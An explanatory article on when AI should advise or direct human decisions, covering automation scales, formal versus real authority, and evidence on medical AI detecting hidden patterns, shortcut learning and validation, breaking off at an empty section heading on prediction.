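# Advisory and Directive Roles for AI in Human Decisions

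## What is the difference between AI that advises and AI that directs?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can advise or direct in decisions such as whether a patient needs a scan or whether a bank grants a loan. It advises when its output informs a decision that a person still has to make. It directs when its output takes effect unless someone intervenes, or when a person must follow it. The same program, with the same accuracy, can fill either role, because the organisation using it decides what happens after it produces an answer.

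Psychologists who study advice draw a similar distinction. The review *Advice from artificial intelligence* (2024) covers only systems that give input to a human who makes the decision. It excludes "performative" systems, which act with little or no human input, and an intermediate class that acts until a human overseer overrides it. Both excluded classes are directive. The review defines advice as communication about a future action, with an actual or apparent intent to guide that action. The advisory role is somewhat broader than this definition, since a measurement alone can inform a decision without guiding anyone towards an answer.

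### One X-ray, five arrangements

A hypothetical hospital runs a program on every chest X-ray to look for possible lung cancer. The decision is whether the patient gets a CT scan, which shows the lungs in much finer detail.

In the most modest arrangement, the program only supplies information. For example, it might outline a shadow in the left lung, measure it at eleven millimetres, and show last year's image beside it. A radiologist, the doctor who reads the images, then works out what the shadow might be and decides whether to order a follow-up scan, which won't happen unless she orders it.

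Suppose the program also recommends a next step by printing "CT within two weeks" beside the outline. The radiologist has less to work out and may lean towards agreeing, but the patient still gets a scan only if she orders one.

The hospital could instead make the recommendation a default. The program books a CT for Thursday, and the booking stands unless the radiologist cancels it by noon on Wednesday. The program's analysis is the same as before, but its role has changed from advisory to directive, because a scan that the radiologist used to have to start now goes ahead if she does nothing.

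An AI's instruction can be binding even when a person has to carry it out. For example, a hospital rule might require a booking clerk to arrange a CT for every patient the program flags. If the clerk forgets, no scan is booked. But the clerk isn't allowed to decide otherwise, so refusing would be a breach of duty, not a medical judgement. The definition of the directive role therefore includes obligation as well as inaction. A test that considered only whether a person has to act would treat the clerk the same as the radiologist who receives a recommendation.

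Finally, the program can act by itself. It books the scan and writes to the patient before any member of staff sees the case. Nobody has to do anything for this to happen, and there is no set point at which anyone can object, although an auditor may find a mistake months later.

Between these arrangements there are many intermediate ones. A veto window can last a week or ten seconds. A hospital can leave the radiologist free to reject a recommendation but demand a written reason each time, which brings the recommendation closer to an instruction. Advisory and directive are therefore regions of a scale, and the border between them lies where inaction or obligation is enough to give the output effect. (Statutes have their own definitions of an automated decision, which need not follow this border.)

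A single program can also both advise and direct. It might clear the images it scores as normal without a human reader and only make recommendations about the rest. For this reason, *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) treats authority as specific to each action. The paper defines authority as permission to turn a contribution or recommendation into a consequential decision or action, and it separates permission to propose from permission to approve, execute or stop. In the research systems it studies, an AI "critic" may find a flaw in an experiment but have no authority to halt it.

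*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) instead represents the scale as a weight between 0 and 1. The organisation multiplies the AI's recommendation by the weight, multiplies a recommendation from an independently validated process by the remainder, and acts on the sum. If the AI proposes a credit limit of $20,000, the reference process proposes $10,000 and the weight is 0.3, the customer gets $13,000. The weight is exact and easy to adjust as evidence about the AI comes in. It suits quantities better than yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to book a scan, because those have no intermediate option. It also doesn't measure who must act. A bank could give the AI a weight of 0.3 and then apply the result automatically, with no person involved at any point.

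### Levels and functions of automation

Engineers worked on this problem long before machine learning made it common. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, where an operator could hand a routine job to a computer and take control back when something went wrong. Their report is the origin of a ten-level scale of automation. In the version that later researchers usually cite, it runs as follows:

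1. The computer gives no help; the person decides and acts.
2. The computer sets out all the options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always tells the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and tells the person only on request.
9. It acts, and tells the person only if it so decides.
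10. It decides and acts on everything and ignores the person.

Levels 2 to 5 are advisory because nothing happens without a person's decision. The border falls between level 5, where a person must approve the computer's action, and level 6, where the computer acts unless a person vetoes it. Above level 6, the levels differ mainly in how much the person learns about what the computer has done, which matters because people cannot correct an action they never hear of. The scale is based on machines that carried out their own choices, so it has no level for binding instructions, such as when a clerk must carry out a machine's choice.

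Another weakness of a single ladder is that it gives one number to a system that does several things. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides the work into four functions, each with its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. In the X-ray case with a recommendation, the hospital's computers fetch the old images without help and the program does much of the analysis. The radiologist selects the action, and once she clicks "order", the booking system may do the rest. Automation is high in three functions and much lower in selection, which determines whether the patient has a scan. An older hospital might automate only filing and booking, leaving the analysis to doctors who read every film unaided.

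Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke (2025), in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, use the same functions to argue that many supposedly supportive tools automate more than their designers intend. They class the usual recommendation system as highly automated because it completes the analysis and selection before the person begins, leaving the person to reason backwards from its answer. Of the less automated designs they describe, the Reflection Machine asks the decision-maker questions and recommends nothing, and Evaluative AI sets out evidence for and against each hypothesis. They rank a recommendation close to a default with a veto, whereas the test of who must act puts the two on opposite sides of the line between advising and directing. The results differ because the ranking is based on who does the thinking, and the test on whose act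 gives the result effect. A design can therefore require the radiologist's signature and still take over most of the work of judgement.

Researchers dispute how much the levels predict. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with Kaber, a fellow human-factors researcher, that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions often don't match observations of real work. Outcomes probably depend on more than how people process information. The levels are still useful for describing a design, but they are a poor basis for forecasting how well the people in it will perform.

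*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five levels of autonomy for AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser. Each level is named after the user's role. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent. A consultant gives preferences or expertise when the agent, which leads the work, asks for them. The consultant can also comment and request changes, but may have no way to take over directly. An approver hears from the agent only when it needs consent for specified risky steps. An observer only monitors. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which rates the risks of agents that organisations build for themselves, adopts these levels and calls for stricter controls as autonomy rises.

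Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent can have low autonomy if its developer makes it consult the user before each action, and a weak one can run unattended on a narrow task. An agent at their approver level combines the advisory and directive roles. It is advisory for the risky steps on the developer's list and directive for everything else, so the developer decides how much authority the user keeps.

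### Formal and effective authority

The arrangements so far describe who has the right to decide, but economists have long known that the person with this right may not control the outcome. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. In its model, a subordinate looks for projects and suggests one, and a superior may overrule any proposal. Each can spend effort to find out what the projects are worth. If the superior finds out, she picks the project she prefers. Otherwise, she approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because choosing blindly could turn out much worse.

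The superior's expected payoff is

E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

where E is the probability that she learns what the projects are worth, e is the same probability for the subordinate, and B is the value to her of her best project. The number α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of B that she can expect from the subordinate's favourite, so it measures how well their interests match. The last term, g(E), is the cost of her effort. Suppose that E is 0.2 and e is 0.9. The superior then makes the choice herself in 20% of cases. In 72% (0.8 × 0.9) the subordinate's proposal goes through, and in the remaining 8% neither knows enough and nothing happens. She holds formal authority in every case and effective authority in a fifth of them.

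By the same formula, the superior has less reason to check as the subordinate becomes better informed. A small increase in E brings her B × (1 − α·e) per unit, not counting the effort this takes. With α at 0.9, that is 0.55B when the subordinate is informed half the time and only 0.19B when he is informed nine times in ten. Aghion and Tirole add other conditions that give the subordinate more effective authority, including an overloaded superior and urgent decisions.

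The same reasoning applies, with some adjustment, when the superior is a radiologist with a long queue of images and the subordinate is a program. A program has no career to advance, so α has to stand for the gap between what its developers trained it to do and what the hospital wants. The superior in the model also knows α, while a radiologist may have little idea how reliable the program is for an unusual patient. Rubber-stamping is sensible in the model, so a high approval rate alone doesn't show whether a person has a good adviser or has stopped checking.

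*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority to AI in management. It argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers keep the formal sign-off. A manager choosing from the system's list, for example, cannot pick a supplier it omits. Zheng and colleagues argue that human approval is substantive only if the person can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and override the recommendation or refer it to someone more senior. Otherwise, they warn, approval may become a formality, and the person may take the blame for results they could not control. The European Union's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2026), likewise holds that the effectiveness of human oversight depends heavily on how organisations design and implement it. Evidence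 from real workplaces is needed to establish how often advice settles a decision. A system can also have formal authority without real authority, as when staff quietly ignore output that formally binds them.

### In, on and out of the loop

Much public debate uses a shorter vocabulary, in which a human is "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. Later writers still quote the definitions in *Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch's 2012 report on autonomous weapons. With a human in the loop, a robot can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it does so under the oversight of an operator who can override it. With a human out of the loop, it does so without human input or interaction. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) gives looser, general definitions: direct human involvement in a process, human oversight of an otherwise automated process, and the absence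 of humans from it.

In the hospital, the radiologist is in the loop when the program gives her information or a recommendation. She is on the loop when the program's choice takes effect unless she vetoes it, and out of the loop when the program acts by itself. The booking clerk is also in the loop in DiNapoli's general sense, because the clerk is directly involved and no scan happens without the clerk's action, but the clerk decides nothing. Similarly, Human Rights Watch counted some weapons with a human on the loop as fully autonomous because the supervision was too limited to make a difference. The terms describe where a person stands in a process, but not whether that person has the time, information and permission to change the result.

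### Counting right and wrong answers

Whether an AI system deserves more authority depends partly on how often it is right. The standard measures of this compare each judgement with a ground truth, meaning the correct answer. For lung cancer, the ground truth might be a biopsy or the patient's health two years later. Sometimes it is only the majority view of a panel of radiologists. If the program then spots a tumour that the whole panel missed, it is marked wrong, so no score can show that the program is better than the panel.

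Suppose the hospital's program reads 1,000 X-rays, and the ground truth is that 20 of the patients have cancer.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program flags the image | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| Program does not flag it | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the program flags, 18 of 20, or 90%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients it does not flag, 882 of 980, which is also 90%. The other 98 healthy patients are false alarms. They make up 10% of the healthy patients but 84% of the flags, and people often confuse these two percentages. They differ so much because the base rate, the share of all patients who have the disease, is only 2%. If the base rate were 20%, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 180 correct flags and 80 false alarms, so most flags would be right. A low base rate also makes accuracy misleading.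 The program is correct for 900 patients out of 1,000, while a program that never flagged anyone would be correct for 980 but find no cancer.

Most such programs give each patient a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the program flags a patient. A lower threshold catches more cancers but also raises more false alarms. The AUC ("area under the curve") summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect ranking. A hospital can't use the AUC alone to choose a threshold or to predict how many false alarms that threshold will produce.

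The effect of the program's errors depends on its role. When it only recommends, a false alarm leads to a needless scan if the radiologist agrees with it. When it sets a default, each of the 98 false alarms leads to a needless scan unless she finds and cancels it.

Four more terms describe people and AI working together. Augmentation means that a person with AI does better than the person alone. Synergy means that the two together do better than either alone. If a radiologist is right in 80% of cases, the program in 90%, and the two together in 85%, that is augmentation without synergy, and the hospital would have made fewer errors using the program alone. Overreliance is following wrong AI advice, as when the radiologist orders a scan because of one of the 98 false alarms. Underreliance is rejecting correct AI advice, as when she dismisses one of the 18 correct flags. Dixon cites experiments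 that found both, including underreliance among people who had seen an algorithm make a mistake.

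## Can AI detect patterns that people cannot perceive?

AI programs can detect signs of disease in scans, heart tracings and heart sounds that trained clinicians miss, and researchers have confirmed some of these abilities on new patients. Other programs seemed just as capable but turned out to be recognising which hospital or X-ray machine an image came from, or a letter in its corner.

Whether people can perceive the patterns a program detects bears on whether it should advise or direct. When a program outlines a shadow on a lung, the radiologist can judge the shadow for herself. If the program's warning is based on a pattern she can't see, she can order another test or decide how much to trust the program in general, but she can't evaluate the basis for this particular warning.

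### How a pattern can escape people

Some signals are too faint for the senses. A digital X-ray typically stores thousands of shades of grey, many more than a person can tell apart on a screen, so two patches of tissue can differ in the file but look identical. A microphone can pick up vibrations of the heart that are too quiet or too low in pitch for a person to hear.

Other signals are spread over too many weak features for a person to combine by eye. Suppose that 40 measurements of an organ each differ between sick and healthy people by an average of only a fifth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much people vary). Ranking patients by any one of them is barely better than chance, with an AUC of about 0.56. If the measurements follow bell curves and vary independently, adding up all 40 gives an AUC of about 0.81. Real measurements are often correlated, so the gain is usually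 smaller.

People could learn to recognise some other patterns if they got feedback, without which practice teaches very little. An eye doctor knows a patient's sex from the record, so she never guesses it from the retina and then checks her answer. A radiologist who passes a scan as normal may never hear that the patient developed cancer sixteen months later.

When experts miss a pattern, that alone doesn't show which of these explanations is right, but the remedies differ. Image processing might make a faint signal visible, and labelled examples might teach experts to recognise an unfamiliar one. A signal made of hundreds of weak features will probably always need a computer.

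A neural network can learn all of these patterns through the same training procedure. Developers collect images or recordings and label each one, ideally using a separate and more reliable test. The network receives an image as a grid of numbers, one or more for each pixel. It multiplies and adds these numbers through many layers, using adjustable values called weights, and produces a score between 0 and 1. A training algorithm compares the score with the label, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many thousands of repetitions, the developers test the network on patients who were not in the training data.

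A difference of two shades in four thousand still changes the numbers the network receives. If the difference recurs across a large area, the network can average out the random variation that hides it. Later layers can add up features that mean little separately. The labels also give the network feedback that a clinician never received.

The source of the training labels limits what a neural network can learn. Doctors have long screened for diseased heart valves by listening for murmurs, the sounds of turbulent blood flow. Earlier developers trained programs on heart recordings that experts had labelled as containing a murmur or not. McDonald, Gales and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of AI-Enhanced auscultation for valvular heart disease screening*, point out that such a program is unlikely to outperform the experts, because it learns to reproduce their labels. The team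 instead labelled each recording with the result of an ultrasound scan of the same patient's heart. A valve that leaks without an audible murmur is then labelled as diseased, so the network can learn to detect any quieter sound that accompanies the leak.

### Sex from the retina and race from X-rays

Many doctors first took this possibility seriously because of a result from photographs of the retina, at the back of the eye. Poplin and colleagues reported in 2018 that a network could tell men from women in such photographs with an AUC of 0.97, according to the review *Application of Deep Learning to Retinal-Image-Based Oculomics for Evaluation of Systemic Health*. The network also estimated age with an average error of about 3.3 years, but was less good at identifying smokers (AUC 0.71). The researchers made attention maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output.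 For sex, the maps highlighted the optic disc, the blood vessels and the macula. These are the main landmarks of any retinal photograph, so the maps did little to narrow down which features the network was using.

Yamashita and colleagues later looked for retinal features that people could use to tell sex from a retina. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) noted in their reply, *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, that nobody had yet replicated Poplin's result. If usable features exist, eye doctors' inability to make this judgement may be due as much to lack of practice as to the limits of their vision.

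AI's ability to detect race in X-rays has proved harder to explain. Radiologists had generally assumed that a chest X-ray contained no usable information about a patient's race. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which the paper treats as a social category, not a biological one. On X-rays from hospitals that had supplied no training images, the AUC ranged from 0.91 to 0.99. It was 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT and 0.81 for mammograms.

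The researchers then tried to find out what the networks were using. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and the diagnoses attached to the images reached at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached about 0.65. When the team removed bone-density information, the AUC for identifying Black patients was still around 0.95. Networks trained on images from a single machine or hospital also kept their performance, which counts against the idea that they were recognising equipment.

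Tests on degraded images produced the strangest results. With a filter that removed broad shapes and kept only fine texture, performance stayed high even when a person could no longer make out any anatomy. It also stayed high with a filter that removed fine texture and kept broad shapes, until the images were very badly blurred. At a resolution of 160 by 160 pixels the AUC was above 0.95, and even at 4 by 4 pixels the network did better than chance. When the images were divided into nine squares, removing any one square made little difference, and the network did almost as well with most single squares as with the whole image. In one set of tests, however, Gichoya and colleagues found that the AUC fell to between 0.74 and 0.80 on noisy images and to between 0.64 and 0.72 on blurred ones.

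The information therefore seems to be repeated in many places across the image, which fits the explanation that people miss it because they cannot combine enough weak features. This doesn't establish what those features are, and Gichoya and colleagues accept that several known factors acting together might account for part of the result. In heart ultrasound, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks could predict age and sex at new institutions, but that race predictions were weaker and did not transfer well. The networks appeared to infer race indirectly from other characteristics that differed between the groups. This doesn't overturn the X-ray finding, but it is a reason to doubt that AI can read race from every kind of medical image.

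### Heart disease from electrical signals and sounds

The most thoroughly tested medical examples use the electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. An ECG is quick and cheap but does not directly measure how well the heart pumps. Doctors measure that with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan that shows what share of the blood in the main pumping chamber leaves with each beat (the ejection fraction). Developers have trained neural networks to predict the echocardiogram result from an ECG.

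*Multisite, External Validation of an AI-Enabled ECG Algorithm*, a 2026 study of 13,960 patients at four sites in the United States, found that the algorithm detected low ejection fraction with an AUC of 0.92, a sensitivity of 84.5% and a specificity of 83.6%. About 8% of the patients had the condition, including 30.5% of those the algorithm flagged and 1.6% of the rest. A flag is therefore a good reason to order an ultrasound scan but a poor basis for a diagnosis.

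Some of this information lies outside the signs that cardiologists look for. Hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle, often changes the ECG in recognisable ways. According to the review *Non-Echocardiographic Evaluation of Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy*, one network detected the disease with an AUC of 0.96 and did as well on patients whose ECGs were normal by the usual criteria. Those criteria couldn't identify the disease in these patients, so the network must have used something else. The result doesn't show whether it was responding to the heart muscle or to some other difference between the patients.

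Prospective tests, which follow patients from the time the program is used, give stronger evidence. In a Taiwanese hospital, *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* randomly assigned 13,631 inpatients who were not under a cardiologist's care. Doctors received the AI's reading of the ECG for about half of them. Within 30 days, 1.5% of that group had a new diagnosis of low ejection fraction, against 1.1% of the others. About 17% of each group had an echocardiogram. The program seems to have helped doctors choose whom to scan, since the share of scans that found the condition rose from 20.2% to 34.2%, according to the review *Translational maturity of artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography varies across cardiovascular diseases* (Chen, Huang and Hou, 2026).

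Chen and colleagues also describe a prospective study of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy that gives an idea of the effort involved. A program screened 145,848 ECGs and raised 4,348 alerts, and users opened 69% of the alerts. The researchers enrolled 217 patients and found 17 new cases.

Detecting more disease does not necessarily help patients. *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* compares the Taiwanese trial with an earlier one in primary care, which also increased diagnoses, and notes that neither was designed to measure whether patients benefited. A review from May 2026, *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools for the Screening of Structural and Valvular Heart Disease*, found earlier detection in trials but no reduction in deaths or hospital admissions for heart failure.

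Heart sounds allow a more direct comparison with human senses, because the doctor and the program can receive the same recording. McDonald and colleagues collected recordings from 1,767 British patients and set aside 263 of the patients for testing. Their network detected significant valve disease with a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 82%. Fourteen general practitioners listened to recordings from the same patients and, taken together, had a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 64%. On the sum of sensitivity and specificity, the network scored higher than thirteen of the doctors and tied with the other.

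The network performed best on conditions that produce the loudest sounds. It caught 98% of severe cases of aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart, but only 58% of moderate leaks in the same valve. The researchers chose the threshold for flagging a case after seeing the results and recruited many patients from hospitals, so the network would probably catch a smaller share of cases in ordinary screening. The doctors were also at a disadvantage because they could not examine or question the patients.

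The AI's advantage was larger in a prospective study of 357 older patients, *Artificial-intelligence-enabled digital stethoscope improves point-of-care screening* (2026). Only 13 of the patients had the disease. The AI stethoscope detected 12 of them (92.3% sensitivity), while primary care clinicians listening in the usual way detected 6 (46.2%). The AI also raised false alarms for 13.1% of the patients without the disease, about three times the clinicians' rate.

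Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026), in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, randomly assigned 205 British practices either to receive AI stethoscopes and training or to continue as before. After a year, the rate of new heart failure diagnoses was no higher in the practices with the device. Clinicians there rarely used it, recording 12,725 examinations among some 702,000 registered patients, so the trial shows little about what the algorithm can detect. Use of the stethoscope was associated with more diagnoses, but clinicians chose whom to examine, so the association is weaker evidence than the randomised comparison.

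A randomised trial in Nigeria had a better result in a narrower group. *Artificial intelligence in early heart failure detection* reports that an AI stethoscope doubled detection of pregnancy-related heart muscle disease compared with routine obstetric care.

### Cancers in scans that clinicians had read as normal

Pancreatic cancer usually causes no symptoms until it has spread. However, some patients had an abdominal CT scan for another reason months or years before their diagnosis. Researchers can review those scans knowing that the patient later developed cancer, which is feedback the original radiologist did not have.

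For *Next-generation AI for visually occult pancreatic cancer detection in a low-prevalence setting*, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) gathered 219 such scans, all of which radiologists had read as free of cancer, and 1,243 scans from people who did not develop the disease. Their system, REDMOD, outlines the pancreas and then measures its texture. The ASCO Post's *AI Model Enables Earlier Detection of Pancreatic Cancer on Routine CT Scans* explains that the team began with 968 measurements per scan and kept 40 that were informative and did not repeat one another. Nine-tenths of the 40 came from images that the software had filtered to bring out texture at different scales. Those filtered measurements gave an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.74 without filtering. REDMOD therefore seems to have two advantages over the eye, because it brings out fine texture and combines many weak signs.

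In the test group of 493 people, REDMOD flagged 73% of the 63 who later had a cancer diagnosis, at a median of 475 days beforehand. Radiologists who examined the scans for comparison caught 38.9%. For scans taken more than two years before diagnosis, the figures were 68% and 23%. Some of the signs were apparently visible to a person who was looking for cancer, then, even though the first reader had passed the scan. (Sensitivity alone can't settle the comparison, because a reader who flags more people will catch more cancers.)

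REDMOD also flagged almost 19% of the people without cancer. About one person in eight in the test group had the disease, far more than among ordinary patients. If a hospital ran REDMOD on 1,000 people, ten of whom had an early cancer, it could expect about seven correct flags and 187 false ones. BMJ Group reports that the researchers want to test it on high-risk people, such as those with unexplained weight loss and newly diagnosed diabetes, before doctors use it widely.

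A different system, PANDA, looks for pancreatic tumours on CT scans taken without the injected dye that normally makes tumours easier to see. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer*, its sensitivity on these scans was 34.1% higher than the average radiologist's, and its specificity was 99.9% in the records of 20,530 consecutive patients. With so few false alarms, hospitals could conceivably use it to routinely check scans taken for other reasons. The same review found no evidence that any AI for pancreatic imaging had led to earlier treatment or longer survival.

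*AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* reports a prospective test. Researchers used an AI program to score mammograms that radiologists had read as negative, invited women with the top 6.9% of scores to join a trial, and randomly assigned the participants to have an MRI scan or not. The scans found 64 cancers per thousand examinations, nearly four times the rate in an earlier trial that had selected women by breast density. This confirms that the scores identify women with cancers that the normal reading had missed. A high score can also reflect a woman's general risk or tissue that tends to hide tumours, so the result doesn't prove that the program had detected each tumour on the mammogram.

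### Shortcuts

Training rewards a network for matching the labels, however it does so. If most of the cancer scans in a collection came from one machine and most of the healthy scans from another, the network could predict cancer from the machine's characteristic noise. Researchers call a feature a shortcut if it predicts the label in the training data without reflecting the condition of interest. A network's ability to use differences that people can't see is a strength, but it also makes its shortcuts hard for people to notice.

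During the COVID-19 pandemic, many groups quickly built programs to detect the disease on chest X-rays, often taking the COVID-19 images from one source and the healthy ones from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such programs and tested them. The programs were almost perfect on images from the original sources, but their AUC fell to between 0.7 and 0.8 on images from other hospitals. They had been relying partly on the text and letters that mark the left or right side of an X-ray, the patient's position, and the edges of the image. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* cites an earlier pneumonia program that had similarly learned to identify where each X-ray came from.

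In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks on more than 25,000 knee X-rays to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. The AUC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. A knee X-ray cannot plausibly show either habit, but it does carry traces of the clinic, the equipment and the patient's sex and race, which are associated with differences in diet. An AUC of 0.73 is no worse than some published results for real medical conditions, including the 0.71 for smoking in retinal photographs. If the target had been more believable, readers might well have accepted the result as a discovery.

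Another problem is that general-purpose AI models that read both text and images can sometimes answer without the image. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) removed the images from medical test questions and found that leading models still often chose the right answer. The question's wording, the answer options and general medical knowledge can be enough. A high score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a model can detect anything in a scan.

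Even without an obvious shortcut, performance often drops at a new hospital, where the patients, the machines and the way doctors record diagnoses may differ. Otabor, Hassan and colleagues (2026), in *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*, ran a publicly released ECG program on 45,878 patients at another centre. The AUC for structural heart disease as a whole fell modestly, from 0.820 on the program's own test data to 0.790, but for aortic stenosis it fell from 0.859 to 0.783.

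The program ranked patients reasonably well, but its probabilities for individual diseases were much less trustworthy. On average, it gave patients a 40% probability of aortic stenosis, when only 5% had it. A doctor who took that figure literally would have been badly misled. The probabilities were also far too high on the program's original test data, so the new hospital did not cause the error. A simple correction removed most of the error.

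AI programs can perform worse for some groups of patients than for others. Chen and colleagues cite a program that uses ECGs to detect cardiac amyloidosis, a buildup of abnormal protein in the heart. Its AUC was 0.84 overall but 0.66 among Hispanic patients.

### Separating signal from shortcut

External validation means testing a program on data from places that supplied none of its training data. It exposed the COVID-19 detectors' reliance on X-ray markings and borders because these differ between hospitals. It is less effective at revealing shortcuts that work everywhere. Older people have more heart disease in every country, so a program that did little more than estimate age from an ECG would keep some of its accuracy wherever it was tested. Race could be a similar shortcut, and Gichoya and colleagues warn that networks can learn to detect it from images without anyone intending it.

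Researchers can also mask part of the input. If a program for lung disease performs just as well after they black out the lungs, it's using information from elsewhere in the image. Gu and colleagues went further and removed the images entirely from questions they put to language models. Masking is less informative when the signal is spread across the image, as with race in X-rays, where no single region was necessary. It also shows where the useful information is but not what it is. For example, a program that relies on the pancreas might be responding to the patient's age.

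Researchers can use matched controls to address suspected shortcuts one at a time. They choose healthy patients who resemble the sick ones in age, sex, scanner or date, so that these features no longer predict the label. Mukherjee and colleagues matched their scans by age, sex and scan date, but the cancer group was still older on average (69 versus 64), so texture that changes with age could have helped REDMOD a little. Researchers can also test how well a suspected feature predicts the label on its own, as Gichoya and colleagues did with body-mass index and diagnoses. Both methods depend on someone thinking of the right feature, and there is no complete list of possible shortcuts to check.

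In a prospective trial, researchers fix the program and its threshold in advance and apply them to patients as they arrive, so they cannot choose convenient cases or adjust the threshold afterwards. Ideally, everyone has the reference test, including people the program did not flag, because otherwise nobody learns how many cases it missed. Random assignment adds a comparison with ordinary care. Such a trial can establish that a program is useful without explaining why it works. If a program found more heart failure by estimating age very accurately, the extra diagnoses would still be real, but doctors could have got much of the benefit from the patient's recorded age.

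No single test is enough, and the main results have passed different ones. Detection of low ejection fraction from ECGs has the best support, with validation at several sites and randomised trials that produced extra diagnoses. REDMOD was tested with matched controls and produced the same result for 90–92% of patients on repeat scans. It also cleared healthy people at consistent rates in two outside groups, with specificities of 81.3% and 87.5%. Those groups tested only specificity, so it is not yet known how many early cancers REDMOD would catch in new patients.

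### Putting machine-found patterns into human terms

If people could learn what a network has found, the radiologist could check it again. Researchers usually try to show this with attention maps, which mostly fail because they show where the network found something but not what it found. An eye doctor who sees a bright patch over the optic disc still doesn't know how a man's disc differs from a woman's.

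In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) developed a method that does produce descriptions of the patterns a model finds. They studied how North Carolina judges decided whether to jail defendants before trial. A network that received only the defendant's mugshot accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in these decisions. Familiar explanations, such as age, sex, race and how trustworthy a face looks, covered only part of the information the network used.

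To find the rest, the researchers built a second system that could generate realistic faces and alter them gradually. They used it to make pairs of images of the same invented person, one that the first network rated likely to be jailed and one that it rated unlikely. They then asked ordinary people how the two differed, and many said that one looked better groomed. The researchers collected grooming ratings for the real mugshots and confirmed that judges jailed well-groomed defendants less often. After accounting for grooming, they repeated the process and found that defendants with fuller or heavier faces were also less likely to be jailed.

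Everyone in the courtroom could see both features, so people could have perceived these patterns but had overlooked them. The patterns also describe the judges' behaviour, and nothing in the study suggests that a well-groomed defendant is less dangerous. A court that learned of the pattern would presumably want to stop following it.

Chen and colleagues describe a small, single-centre study of cardiac amyloidosis in which researchers used detailed electrical maps of the heart to work out a rule that doctors could apply by eye to an ordinary ECG. Cardiologists identified the disease with an AUC of 0.69 before learning the rule and 0.97 afterwards. The ECGs already contained the information, and a short lesson was enough to let cardiologists use it. A rule like this also lets a second doctor check the first doctor's reading, which no one can do with a sum of 40 texture measurements.

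Chess offers a harder test, because the best programs are much stronger than any person and learned without human games. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned by playing against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched its internal calculations for concepts, represented as directions in the space of numbers that the network uses to encode a position. They kept a concept only if examples of it helped another network choose better moves and it appeared to be absent from games between people.

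Four grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set. The players received no definitions of the concepts. The concepts often combined several plans or gave up material for a distant advantage, and some may not have a short definition. The study had no comparison group of players who practised without seeing the solutions, and it counted moves as correct when they matched AlphaZero's.

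## Can AI track and predict outcomes better than people?

Statistical formulas have matched or beaten expert judgement at many kinds of prediction since the 1950s. Recently, AI systems have predicted hurricane paths more accurately than most official forecasts and matched skilled forecasters of world events. But AI is still poor at predicting how individual lives will turn out, and a sepsis program used at hundreds of American hospitals missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers tested it. Even an accurate prediction can lead to a bad decision, because knowing someone's risk is different from knowing how much a particular decision would help them.

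When a program finds a tumour on an X-ray, a doctor can usually confirm it with another test because the tumour is already there. A prediction is about something that hasn't happened yet, so nobody can check it until later, and by then the decision it informed may have changed the outcome.

### Experts against formulas

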